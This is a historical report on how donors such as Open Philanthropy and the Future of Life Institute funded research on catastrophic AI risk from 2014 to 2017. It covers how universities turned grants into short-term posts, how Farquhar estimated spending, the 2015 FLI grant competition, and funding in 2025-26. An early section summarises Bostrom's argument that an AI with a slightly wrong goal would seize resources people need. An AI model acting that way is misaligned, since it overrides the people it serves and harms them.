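# Funding for research on risks from advanced AI in the mid-2010s, and the academic posts it created

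## The field in 2014 and how universities create research posts

Between 2014 and 2017, a few donors and foundations began to pay for research on how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might cause a catastrophe. Universities in Oxford, Cambridge, London and Berkeley used part of the money to create research posts, most of them temporary. People in this field use the term "AI safety" to mean research on preventing such a catastrophe, which is much narrower than the general study of reliable software.

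In 2014, research on risks from advanced AI had no academic departments of its own and very few professors. The new funding therefore had to go through universities whose hiring procedures had developed around older disciplines.

### The risks and the people who studied them

The 2015 report *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), shows most clearly how a donor of the period understood the risks. Open Philanthropy's staff thought it plausible that, some time this century, people would build systems able to do many or even all of the cognitive tasks that humans do. People might misuse such systems as weapons or for social control, or someone might build a very powerful system whose aims conflicted with human interests and lose control of it. At worst, both dangers counted as existential risks, meaning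 risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

The argument about loss of control came mainly from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford. He argued that once a machine could do most human jobs about as well as a typical person, the step to a machine far more intelligent than any human could be very quick, leaving people little time to correct mistakes. If the machine's designers had given it a slightly wrong or incomplete goal, it would have a reason to take resources that people need, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources. In Bostrom's best-known illustration, an AI that manages a factory has the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it converts first the Earth and then much of the universe into paperclips. Open Philanthropy stressed that the machine could be dangerous without misunderstanding anyone, because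 it would be very competently pursuing the exact goal in its program.

The same staff called the argument highly speculative and listed reasons for doubt. Advanced AI might arrive first as a set of narrow tools that would not act in the world on their own, such as a program that reads scientific papers and proposes experiments. Progress might also be slow, as it was in chess, where programs took decades to advance from the level of the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone. Early research might also prove redundant if people living closer to the arrival of advanced AI did the important work. Open Philanthropy still favoured preparing, because the stakes were so large and so few people were working on the problem.

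In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017), Daniel Dewey, who ran this area of Open Philanthropy's grantmaking, separated misalignment risks from strategic risks. Misalignment risks concern whether AI systems will reliably do what people want, and strategic risks concern how governments, companies and other powerful actors respond to advanced AI. The distinction matters for hiring because work on misalignment, or technical AI safety, needs computer scientists and mathematicians, while AI strategy, which people later called AI governance, draws on politics, economics, law and philosophy.

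Almost everyone doing either kind of work in 2014 belonged to one of two organisations, which together spent $1.75 million that year, according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). Bostrom founded the first, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, in 2005 with three years of funding. In its early years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides the director, according to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by one of its longest-serving researchers. It made AI a main topic from about 2011 and hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012. The second, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was not part of a university. It was founded in 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety*, and its early money came largely from two technology investors, Peter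 Thiel and Jaan Tallinn. MIRI's researchers worked on mathematics and formal logic and paid little attention to deep learning, the technique behind much of the recent progress in AI.

The field also had two younger groups, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a volunteer-run non-profit in Boston. They were so new that Open Philanthropy could find no budget figure for either.

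How small the field looks depends on who counts as a member. AI Impacts counted people who saw themselves as working on catastrophic risk from AI. It left out computer scientists who studied related problems, such as how to prove that a program meets its specification, for other reasons. Some of that work may also have been relevant, but a university that wanted to hire specifically on AI risk in 2014 had very few candidates.

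### Why donors took notice

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) grew out of a chapter on AI in a general book on existential risk that he had started in 2009. Sandberg reported that FHI's funding rose substantially after the book's success, and AI Impacts likewise dated the field's growth from its publication. Both accounts are evidence only that the growth followed the book, and Sandberg was Bostrom's colleague. Open Philanthropy's records are better evidence of the book's influence, because its staff wrote down what they had read and what they thought of it. They recommended *Superintelligence* as the most detailed argument for one particular risk, without endorsing all of it. But they already knew of the problem, because staff at GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew, had been discussing the subject with MIRI since 2011. The book's contribution was probably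 a full argument that donors could weigh against those of its critics.

Well-known scientists were warning the public at about the same time. On 1 May 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, published *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence* in the British newspaper *The Independent*. They complained that little serious research on the dangers took place outside non-profit institutes, and named CSER, FHI, MIRI and FLI (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014). Moss (2014), announcing the article for Cambridge's philosophy faculty, pointed out that Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on CSER's advisory board. Tegmark also led FLI. The article associated famous scientists with the field, but because of these ties it was not an independent assessment.

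In January 2015 many prominent AI researchers signed an open letter from FLI calling for research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial". Open Philanthropy's staff were unsure how much to read into the signatures, because loss of control was only one of many topics in the document that accompanied the letter. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, was less hesitant and gave FLI $10 million for research grants that month. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), a copy of FLI's announcement, quotes his explanation: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". He said he agreed with them. Musk already had ties to the field. CSER (2015) described him as one of its advisers and noted that he had just attended FLI's conference in Puerto Rico.

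Visible progress in AI helped prompt the book and the letters. Hawking and colleagues mentioned self-driving cars, a computer's victory in the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and the assistants on people's phones. Open Philanthropy cited surveys in which many AI researchers saw a substantial chance that machines would be able to do most human jobs within 10 to 40 years, though its staff put little weight on the exact numbers. Two of Open Philanthropy's leaders, Berger and Oehlsen, later recalled in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that in 2016 it had estimated at least a 10% chance of AI by 2036 that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

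These donors were thinking decades ahead and did not yet know which policies or techniques would help. According to Berger and Oehlsen, this uncertainty led Open Philanthropy to put its early money into academic research, new institutions and training people. It needed universities for all three.

### From a grant to a job

A donor who pays for academic research rarely employs the researcher. The money goes to a university, where an established academic, the principal investigator, holds the grant, uses it to hire researchers and supervises the work. A project grant pays for one defined piece of research, often with one or two junior researchers. A centre grant sets up a group with several posts, and usually a director and administrators as well. Under both kinds of grant, many of the new jobs are postdocs, which are fixed-term university research jobs normally held by people who have recently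 finished a doctorate. The people who hold these jobs are also called postdocs.

Universities differ in detail, but the order of events is much the same in most of them, and Oxford publishes its current rules.

Researchers have to wait for the money after a grant is awarded. FHI was part of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, so faculty administrators had to process its grants. Sandberg described an office joke about a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, which was what it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. AI Impacts allowed for this kind of delay across the whole field by assuming that researchers who won FLI grants in 2015 spent none of the money until 2016.

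Next, the department needs approval for the post itself. The University of Oxford's *Planning a recruitment* requires it to make a business case, obtain authorisation and check that it has enough money for the whole proposed contract. Someone writes a job description, and specialists then grade the job, which determines its pay band. The department can advertise only after the job has been graded.

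Oxford recommends keeping an advertisement open for two to four weeks. Its model timetable has shortlisting in the fifth week, interviews and an offer in the sixth, and a contract in the seventh. In the mid-2010s, departments that hoped to hire from outside Europe had less freedom to shorten the advertising period, because the visa rules in force until December 2020 set where and for how long they had to advertise. If the grant names a particular person, the department may be able to appoint that person without advertising. This helps a principal investigator who already has someone in mind, but not one looking for a kind of researcher that is still very rare.

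A selection panel draws up the shortlist, interviews the candidates and recommends one of them. Its members are existing staff, sometimes with an outside expert. For mathematics at Oxford, the university's *Guidelines for the appointment of support and academic-related staff* require at least three people on a panel, and at least seven for an academic appointment. Having several people judge candidates against published criteria makes favouritism harder, but it can also make it harder to hire for an unfamiliar subject. Sandberg recalled that in FHI's early years outside faculty members sat on the panels, and some hires had to be people whose work the wider academic community would understand.

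Several months can pass between advertising a post and the new researcher's first day. For an ordinary postdoc in socio-legal studies advertised by the University of Oxford (2025), applications closed on 2 June, interviews took place on 23 June, and the job began on 1 October. That is four months from the closing date to the first day of work, or about five from publication if the advertisement ran for four weeks. In that time a new postdoc may have to finish a thesis, work out a notice period, obtain a visa and move house. With the earlier steps added, if a donor announces a grant one summer, the first new researcher may well not start until the following year.

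The contract for that socio-legal post ran for 12 months. Short contracts are common even when funding is plentiful. For example, the University of Oxford (2017) advertised a post with an initial term of 12 months on a seven-year, £15 million water-security programme.

Most such jobs end when the grant does, largely because the whole contract must be funded, so a department with a three-year grant cannot promise a fourth year. The University of Oxford's *Managing and ending fixed-term contracts* accepts dependence on an external grant as a valid reason for a fixed term, provided that nobody expects the work to continue after the grant ends. Four months before the end date, the department considers alternatives to ending the contract. It warns the researcher at least three months ahead and confirms the ending in writing one month ahead. Researchers with two years' service also get help finding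 another job within the university.

Some researchers move to open-ended contracts. In one University of Oxford health department, the *Policy for transfer from fixed term to open-ended externally funded contracts* (2022) requires a reasonable prospect of further funding and at least four years' service, which nobody on a first three-year grant can have.

These conditions are normal for the profession. Sahin (2026), in *UK academia risks becoming a two-tier workforce*, found that 64% of research-only staff in British universities had fixed-term contracts in 2024-25, while 94% of academics who both taught and did research had open-ended ones. UCU, the lecturers' union, argued in *Information for research managers employing fixed-term staff* that permanent contracts should be the normal form of employment. FHI's leaders, however, found short contracts useful. According to Sandberg, dismissing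 someone at Oxford was close to impossible, so contracts of two or three years let the institute take a chance on unproven people. It offered an extension to perhaps 30% of them, and most of the people it hired were looking for work again within three years.

### What a postdoc needs besides a salary

A postdoc needs a supervisor who knows the subject well enough to tell a promising idea from a dead end, and who has enough standing to hold the grant. Such people were scarce in 2014, when universities offered almost no graduate training in AI safety. They were still scarce in 2017, when AI Impacts called for more principal investigators from mainstream AI research to work on the field's technical problems.

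A research post also depends on its department, which supplies colleagues, an academic affiliation and the administrators who run the hiring. The department's discipline limits who can join. FHI wanted people from many fields but belonged to a philosophy faculty, and Sandberg wrote that senior appointments from other disciplines were nearly impossible to arrange. Because the faculty's capacity to hire was limited, FHI also never spent a large part of its biggest grant.

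A postdoc on a two-year contract also has to start thinking about the next job in the first year. Permanent academic posts are mostly in established disciplines, and the committees that fill them look for publications they recognise. A young philosopher or computer scientist who spent two years on catastrophic risk from AI therefore could not count on such committees to value the work. FHI's researchers felt this pressure in the early years, and sometimes wrote on less relevant topics to pay the bills and fit in with the academics around them.

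The other option was a second post in the field, if one existed when the first contract ended. In early 2017 AI Impacts thought that researchers finishing FLI project grants might move to the larger centres then opening. It also warned that funding might fall sharply in 2018, when the academic grants supporting both FLI's grantees and FHI would run out.

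## How much was spent from 2014 to 2017, and how it was counted

The warning about 2018 came from an attempt to add up everything the field had spent since 2014. Sebastian Farquhar wrote it for the blog of the Centre for Effective Altruism, an Oxford charity, with research funding from FLI, and AI Impacts republished it in February 2017. He estimated that spending rose from $1.75 million in 2014 to $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, and he forecast $10.5 million for 2017. That is growth of 87% in 2015 and 100% in 2016, with another 60% forecast for 2017. His breakdown by type of work, in millions of dollars, was:

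| Type of work | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety: academic | 0 | 0 | 1.22 | 1.48 |
| Technical AI safety: industry | 0 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| Technical AI safety: non-profit | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
| AI strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| AI ethics | 0 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Outreach | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 1.10 |
| Rationality training | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | not given |
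| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 | 9.09 |

The table's total for 2017 is lower than the headline forecast, mainly because the headline includes a guess of $1 million for the Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian non-profit that teaches reasoning skills. The centre spent $920,000 in 2015, but Farquhar counted none of that for 2015 and only $40,000 for 2016. Adding the full budget in 2017 makes the field appear to grow faster than it did. Using the table's figures, the forecast growth for 2017 is 39% rather than 60%.

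The table also seems to have swapped the figures for two of its smaller rows, ethics and outreach. In the budgets Farquhar collected, the largest ethics items for 2017 are $500,000 each for Carnegie Mellon University and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), led from Cambridge. Together they make up most of the $1.10 million that the table shows under outreach.

MIRI and the technology companies accounted for nearly all the growth in 2015, adding about $0.7 million each. In 2016 the largest increase was in academic technical research, from nothing to $1.22 million, almost all of it from FLI's grants. The figures for academic technical research in 2014 and 2015 are zero partly because Farquhar counted FHI's whole budget as AI strategy, although the institute already employed technical researchers in those years. He also wrote that strategy budgets grew by about 20% in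 2016, but his table shows 61%.

### Which organisations counted, and in which year

Farquhar counted organisations that described themselves as working on AI safety and those that others in the field described that way. If only some of an organisation's projects qualified, he estimated those projects' share of its budget. He left out near-term AI policy and related computer science.

Farquhar counted fairly ordinary computer science if it had an FLI grant. For example, he included a Carnegie Mellon project on faster ways to verify AI systems that control physical machinery, but he would have left out a very similar project with a government grant. His count of organisations is loose too. He wrote that more than 50 had AI safety programmes in 2016, but the budgets behind his totals cover 45 programmes, several of them at the same universities, and CSER has no entry of its own.

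He tried to count money in the year people did the work rather than the year a donor announced it. For organisations such as MIRI, he could use annual budgets. For the FLI grants, he applied one schedule to all the winners: nothing in 2015, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and 32% later. He took these percentages from combined figures for the grants and acknowledged they would be wrong for individual projects.

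For example, under this schedule a $300,000 grant that FLI awarded to a professor in 2015 adds nothing to the field's spending that year, $111,000 in 2016, $93,000 in 2017 and $96,000 after that. If Farquhar had counted grants in the year they were awarded, all $300,000 would have fallen in 2015, before the professor had hired anyone.

The academic forecast for 2017 depended heavily on one new centre. Under the schedule, the share of the FLI grants spent each year fell from 37% to 31% in 2017, a drop of about a sixth. Farquhar still forecast that academic spending would rise from $1.22 million to $1.48 million, because he assumed that the new Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley would increase its spending from $50,000 to $500,000. If CHAI had stayed at $50,000, the academic total would have dropped to about $1.03 million. Farquhar warned that slow hiring at the new centres would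 hold spending down, and he had not asked them how quickly they expected to grow.

### How many people the money paid for

The industry figures are the least reliable in the table. Farquhar asked researchers inside and outside the companies roughly how much time people there spent on AI safety, then assumed that each full-time researcher cost $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing. At that rate, the $1.6 million for 2016 equals about five full-time researchers.

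This agrees with his estimates that, at the end of 2016, Google DeepMind had three or four full-time equivalents (FTE) working on safety, and OpenAI and Google Brain had between 0.5 and 1.5. But most of DeepMind's safety researchers had joined right at the end of the year, so the $1.6 million is closer to the yearly cost of the teams that existed in December than to what the companies spent during 2016.

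Academic researchers cost much less to employ. A postdoc at a British university then earned a little over £30,000 a year, or around $42,000 at 2016 exchange rates. If pension contributions, taxes and overheads doubled the cost, each post came to about $85,000 a year. At that rate, $1.6 million would have paid for about 19 postdocs, and the $1.22 million for academic technical research would have paid for 14. The FLI grants also covered students, travel and some of the professors' own time, so 14 is not a count of actual postdocs. Even so, more people probably worked in academic research than in industry in 2016, on a smaller budget.

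Dividing a whole budget by the number of researchers can mislead in the other direction. MIRI was the largest technical group at the end of 2016, with seven research fellows and a budget of $1.75 million. That is $250,000 per fellow, but the budget also covered other staff and running costs.

The difference in cost matters most when someone changes jobs. Farquhar noted that a researcher who left a lightly funded non-profit for OpenAI would cost about ten times as much in his figures. If the cost went from $30,000 to $300,000, the field's recorded spending would rise by $270,000 without anyone new joining it. Several important researchers moved to companies in this period. Farquhar allowed that a researcher might conceivably be ten times as valuable at DeepMind, but his figures don't show whether this is so. Industry spending rose by $0.9 million in 2016, more than a quarter of the field's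 growth, but at his assumed $300,000 per researcher that is only three more people.

### Why the announced sums were so much larger

Musk's gift to FLI in January 2015 was three times as large as the whole field's spending that year. In early 2017 the MIT Media Lab announced a new AI centre with $27 million, more than Farquhar's totals for all four years combined, including the forecast. His estimate included no budget for the centre in 2017 because its plans were still unclear.

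Most of the difference comes from the length of the grants. The Leverhulme Trust, for example, had promised CFI £10 million over ten years. Farquhar recorded $50,000 for CFI in 2016, when it was just opening, and $500,000 in 2017. He also counted only the centre's projects on AI values and policy, because much of its other work was outside his definition.

An announcement also gives the full amount even if the university never manages to spend it, as happened with much of FHI's largest grant.

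Some money also appeared in more than one announcement. The Strategic AI Research Centre (SAIRC), a joint project of Oxford and Cambridge, received funds from Musk and Open Philanthropy through FLI. Adding up the amounts announced by the donors, FLI and the universities could therefore count the same money three times. Farquhar counted SAIRC once, as part of FHI, but thought he might have missed other cases of double counting.

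### A comparison with ordinary AI research

Both the announced sums and the yearly totals were small by the standards of computer science. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), a government agency that funds university research, spent $194.58 million on its division for information and intelligent systems in 2015, according to AI Impacts' *Funding of AI Research*. That is 59 times Farquhar's total for AI safety in the same year. The division's budget grew by $9.7 million between 2014 and 2015, about three times Farquhar's total.

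Of the division's three programmes, Robust Intelligence is the closest to AI. The other two fund research on how people use computers and on managing information. AI Impacts quoted an older estimate that split the division's budget equally among the three. An equal share of the 2015 budget is about $65 million, or 20 times the spending on AI safety. The true ratio could be lower still, because some NSF grants paid for work on reliable or transparent software that Farquhar deliberately left out.

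Private investment in AI start-ups was larger still, at about $5 billion in 2016, according to figures from the market research firm CB Insights that AI Impacts had not checked. Investors put roughly $760 into companies developing or applying AI for every dollar that Farquhar counted in AI safety that year.

### Testing the forecast for 2017

Farquhar called his forecast a very loose guess. It could have been too high if the new centres hired slowly, or too low because it left out FLI's second round of grants and a centre that the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was planning. Other overviews later repeated the table's total of about $9 million as the amount spent in 2017, so their agreement with Farquhar does not confirm the figure.

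Estimates for later years provide a rough test of Farquhar's forecast of $10.5 million for 2017. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with close links to the field, estimated that effective altruist donors spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. To reach that from $10.5 million, spending would have had to grow by 95% a year, almost exactly the average rate Farquhar found between 2014 and 2016. This makes his forecast plausible but only weakly confirms it, because the 2019 figure relied on Open Philanthropy's record of grants, which can count a multi-year grant entirely in one year. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated between $10 million and $50 million for 2020, a much wider range. The bottom of that range is about what Farquhar expected for 2017.

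### Money and staff in 2025 and 2026

Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, is still the field's largest funder. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its work on catastrophic risks reported that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million committed in August.

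For a wider view, Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the main grantmakers one by one. Manifund is itself an online platform for funding such projects. Its figures, in millions of dollars, are:

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to wealthy donors | 60 | 200 |
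| Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation, a British pooled fund | not given | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed mainly by Jaan Tallinn | 35 | 64 |
| Seven smaller funders | about 32 | about 138 |

These rows add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Both sums count some money twice, because several of the funders give to one another or share donors. Some of the 2026 figures are targets or guesses. The OpenAI Foundation, for instance, had not published a list of its AI grants by the start of November.

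These figures again include money that was announced but not yet spent, which Farquhar tried to exclude. Coefficient Giving committed $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, and more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a technical safety group. Farquhar's method would have spread Epoch's grant over the three years, at about $23 million a year, and counted each year's share only as Epoch spent it. Across all its programmes, the OpenAI Foundation had announced $815 million in commitments and paid out nearly $200 million by late September 2026, according to press reports that Manifund cited.

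Even the figures for a single funder depend on which grants are counted. Someone who added up the AI safety grants in Open Philanthropy's public database for 2024 got $63.6 million, well under half of what the funder now reports for that year. For 2025, the public figure is higher than the funder's. Manifund got $409 million by adding together two of the funder's grant lists, one of which probably covers some risks other than AI, while the funder's own figure of $351 million leaves out its work on AI policy. The public lists also omit some very large awards, including $160 million for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* gives Coefficient Giving's 2026 total for all causes as $2 billion, about half of it for global health. The other half would have to cover AI, biosecurity and farm animal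 welfare, so this total is only roughly consistent with the billion expected for AI that year.

The 2025 total is more than a hundred times the $4.96 million that Farquhar found outside the companies in 2016, but comparing the two does not give a true growth rate. Farquhar counted money when it was spent, while the newer totals count it when donors promise it. He also included the companies' safety teams, which the list of grantmakers leaves out. The donors have changed less than the amounts. According to the earlier July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the big funders other than the OpenAI Foundation had all been in the field for a long time.

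Staff numbers have grown too. In 2025, organisations working on AI safety had roughly 600 full-time-equivalent staff in technical research and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy, compared with about 300 and 100 in a 2022 estimate. These figures are guesses based mostly on team pages and published work, and some of the increase comes from a longer list of organisations.

The 2025 data cannot show how many people worked in the field a decade earlier, because the method assigns each organisation its present staff numbers for every year since it was founded. It therefore counts 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010. For 2015, it gives about 50 technical researchers across the field, while one person who was there at the time remembered 30 at most.

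The 2025 figures for the university centres are also uncertain. The count lists 10 FTE at CHAI, but one of its staff estimated that about 18 people there did technical work. It lists 25 at CFI, and a researcher there thought perhaps a quarter of them worked on questions specific to the governance of very advanced AI.

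## The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant competition

Almost all the money that Farquhar counted for academic technical research in 2016 came from one competition, which FLI held in the first half of 2015. Open Philanthropy, which paid for part of the competition, regarded its grants as the first explicitly meant to fund mainstream academic work on AI safety.

### From Puerto Rico to the call for proposals

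In January 2015, 79 people met for three days in Puerto Rico to discuss the future of AI. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), paid for the whole conference, according to the *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016). The meeting produced the open letter, Musk's $10 million pledge and a list of research questions. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark later published a version of the list in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) and stressed that the questions were only examples.

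FLI issued its call for proposals on 22 January, a week after announcing Musk's gift. It planned to award about $6 million in this round and to keep the other $4 million for whichever topics proved most promising. FLI's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) set out two kinds of grant. A project grant of roughly $100,000 to $500,000 would pay a small group of collaborators for up to three years. A centre grant of $500,000 to $1.5 million would set up a new research centre, but FLI wanted centres only for AI policy and forecasting, so a computer scientist who hoped to build a technical group with several posts could apply only for a project grant.

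FLI gave priority to research that would still matter if AI far exceeded its abilities at the time, but any project that made AI more robust or beneficial was eligible. Applicants did not need earlier publications on the subject, since FLI wanted to attract people from other areas. Reviewers were to judge the expected benefit per dollar, and they could consider how much a grant would help someone's career.

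Winners could spend the money on salaries for students, postdocs and other researchers, and on their own summer salaries and teaching buyouts. American professors often receive a university salary for only nine months of the year and use grants to pay themselves over the summer. A teaching buyout pays the department to release a professor from some courses. FLI limited overheads, the share that a university takes for buildings and administration, to 15%, far less than American universities usually charge on government grants. Some applicants did not know whether they were supposed to negotiate this with their universities.

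### Choosing 37 projects

Applicants had less than six weeks to submit an initial proposal, which for a project grant was 300 to 500 words plus a short budget and a CV. Tegmark (2015), in *AI grant results*, reported about 300 applications requesting about $100 million in total. Reviewers invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals of up to 15 pages by 17 May. Outside experts assessed these confidentially, a panel met in late June to decide the awards, and FLI announced 37 winners on 1 July.

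About one in eight applicants won a grant. But the number of applicants is a poor guide to how many people were ready to work on AI safety. FLI polled its reviewers after the first stage to estimate how many proposals were of high quality. When Open Philanthropy's staff read the proposals, they found significantly fewer very strong ones than the poll had implied.

Some of the people who shaped the competition also had links to the winners. Russell and Dewey had both helped to write the list of research questions. Russell won the largest project grant. Dewey helped FLI to run the competition, and FHI, where he worked, won the only centre grant. Open Philanthropy sent representatives to the panel's final meeting and thought that the panel had judged proposals on their quality, without unduly favouring either mainstream academics or people already in the field. This account is useful, but it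 comes from one of the competition's two funders, and FLI's staff reviewed it before publication.

### Why Open Philanthropy added $1.2 million

Open Philanthropy had followed the competition from the start in case good proposals went without funding. Howie Lempel, who ran its work on global catastrophic risks, read the first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei, a technical adviser who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. They concluded that $6 million would not cover all the promising projects. Around May, Open Philanthropy told FLI to expect at least $1 million. After the panel met, Open Philanthropy settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal the panel had placed in its strongest group.

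The extra money also solved a problem with the terms of Musk's gift. FLI had to spend his $6 million at a rate of $2 million a year for three years. A one-year project costing $90,000 would take all $90,000 from the first year's money, while a three-year project with the same budget would take only $30,000 from each year. If FLI funded many short projects, it would run out of money for the first year and have some left over for the third. Open Philanthropy's grant had no such restriction. Lempel also helped redesign about ten budgets, in some cases by persuading applicants to spread a short project over a longer period.

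Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) estimated that about eight of the 37 projects would not have been funded without its money. Even that estimate was uncertain, because FLI might have funded some of the eight by cutting other grants. Judging by their first annual reports, six of the eight were going fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Amodei's place on the review panel may also have mattered. He argued for 11 proposals at the first stage. Ten went through, probably only because of his support, and four of those won grants.

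The staff who worked on the grant also saw a drawback to spreading the money widely. On the advice of some reviewers, FLI told the finalists that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Several applicants told Open Philanthropy that they were thinking of withdrawing, because writing a long proposal for a small grant hardly seemed worthwhile. Those applicants stayed in, but some others with strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the two stages. Open Philanthropy never had the chance to ask them why, but it suspected that the small budgets were part of the reason, and that these departures helped explain why so few of the winners worked on deep learning.

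### Who received the money

FLI announced awards of about $7 million, and its annual report for 2015 gives $7.1 million. The 37 amounts listed in that report add up to only $6.70 million, however, and a more recent page, the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million. The list is the best basis for a breakdown because it names each holder and amount. Sorting the awards by subject gives this result:

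| Subject | Awards | Total ($ million) | Share of money | Share FLI expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science and mathematics | 25 | 4.03 | 60% | 50% |
| Policy, law, ethics, economics and forecasting | 8 | 2.22 | 33% | 35% |
| Conferences and education | 4 | 0.45 | 7% | 15% |

The boundaries between the categories are rough, since several of the computer science projects were about building ethical rules into software. Most of the money in the second row went to Bostrom's new centre, which was awarded $1.5 million. The other seven projects in that row shared $0.72 million.

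Most awards were small, with a median of $125,000. The smallest was $20,000 and the largest project grant, Russell's, was $342,727. Ten of the 32 project grants were below $100,000, the lower end of the range FLI had originally suggested. Seven were for exactly $200,000, perhaps because the panel had trimmed several budgets to the same level. Open Philanthropy recorded that some applicants were unhappy about a decision to lower the average grant to fund more projects.

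Twenty-nine of the awards went to people at universities and one went to someone at IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory. The other seven went to non-profits, including MIRI and the Centre for Effective Altruism, and totalled about $750,000. Some of the university winners were among the most senior people in AI. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, names a president and a past president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence and the president of the field's main international conference organisation.

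Fortune (2015) described the winners as researchers working to prevent calamities caused by AI. That fitted Bostrom's centre and MIRI's project on keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human interests, but it only loosely described projects on the stability of financial markets or the effect of AI on jobs, which others in the field might have called AI ethics or ordinary policy research.

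### What one award could pay for

The average project grant of $149,000 would have paid for one British postdoc, at the figure of about $85,000 a year used earlier, for about 21 months, with nothing left for travel, equipment or the professor's own time. In the United States, Open Philanthropy was surprised that many projects planned to last three years on about $60,000 a year, which was less than it expected a single graduate student to cost.

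André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon University received $200,000 over three years for the project on verifying AI systems that control physical machinery. This is about $67,000 a year, roughly the cost of one student. Nathan Fulton, a doctoral student in Platzer's group, worked on it. He and Platzer developed a way to record a mathematical proof about such a system so that a separate program could check it. Fulton also presented the research at conferences and gave tutorials on the software.

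Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, won $125,000 for a project on a code of ethics for AI research. The philosopher Paula Boddington wrote both papers that FLI credited to this grant in 2016, and helped to organise a workshop for researchers from Oxford and Cambridge. The whole award would have covered about 18 months of a postdoc's employment.

Outside the universities, AI Impacts, the research project that later republished Farquhar's estimates, received $49,310 through MIRI. Grace (2015) explained in *New funding for AI Impacts* that this and another $8,700 from FHI would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left over for workshops and the website. With this funding, AI Impacts no longer urgently needed donations.

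Only Bostrom's award, which was 12 times the median, could support a group of researchers for several years. It was the basis for SAIRC and for new posts in Oxford and Cambridge.

### New posts and redirected work

Most awards were smaller than the full cost of a two-year postdoc, so the competition could not have created many new academic jobs. It mainly affected people who already held such jobs. A professor could use a grant to pay a student already in the department, or to spend a summer on a new question.

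The way FLI paid the grants made hiring harder still. Most projects were due to last several years, but the structure of FLI's own funding required it to issue the money as a series of one-year grants, which made it difficult for departments to offer contracts longer than a year. Grantees told Open Philanthropy that multi-year grants would have made it easier to plan appointments and get their universities to approve them.

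In its 2017 review, Open Philanthropy estimated that only a minority of the grants had clearly led to valuable work that nobody would otherwise have done. It thought that four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow, and that nine others looked promising and would probably not have happened without the competition. Eight grants went to people or organisations in the effective altruism community who would have been somewhat likely to do similar work anyway, and at least some of the six policy and strategy projects might also have gone ahead. Open Philanthropy had not studied the projects closely and had little confidence in these judgements.

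Its staff had also become more worried that some researchers were describing their existing work as AI safety to win money. Stefano Ermon's $250,000 project at Stanford shows why this is difficult to judge. One of its first papers was about the mathematics of hash functions, which have many uses in computing, and how they could help a program estimate probabilities. FLI argued that the approach could make systems easier to verify. That may well be true, but a researcher with no interest in catastrophic risk could have written the same paper.

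FLI aimed partly to redirect established academics, and for a new field this had advantages over creating jobs. The competition gave people who could already supervise students and hold grants a reason to try the subject. Senior academics could also influence much larger funders. A programme director at the National Science Foundation contacted Russell, partly because of FLI's open letter, and Russell argued for including language like FLI's in one of the agency's calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy could not tell whether the competition itself had contributed to this.

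### Counting the papers

By the end of 2016, the grantees had produced "over 40 academic publications", according to the Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report*. The grants had also paid for 15 workshops and five academic courses.

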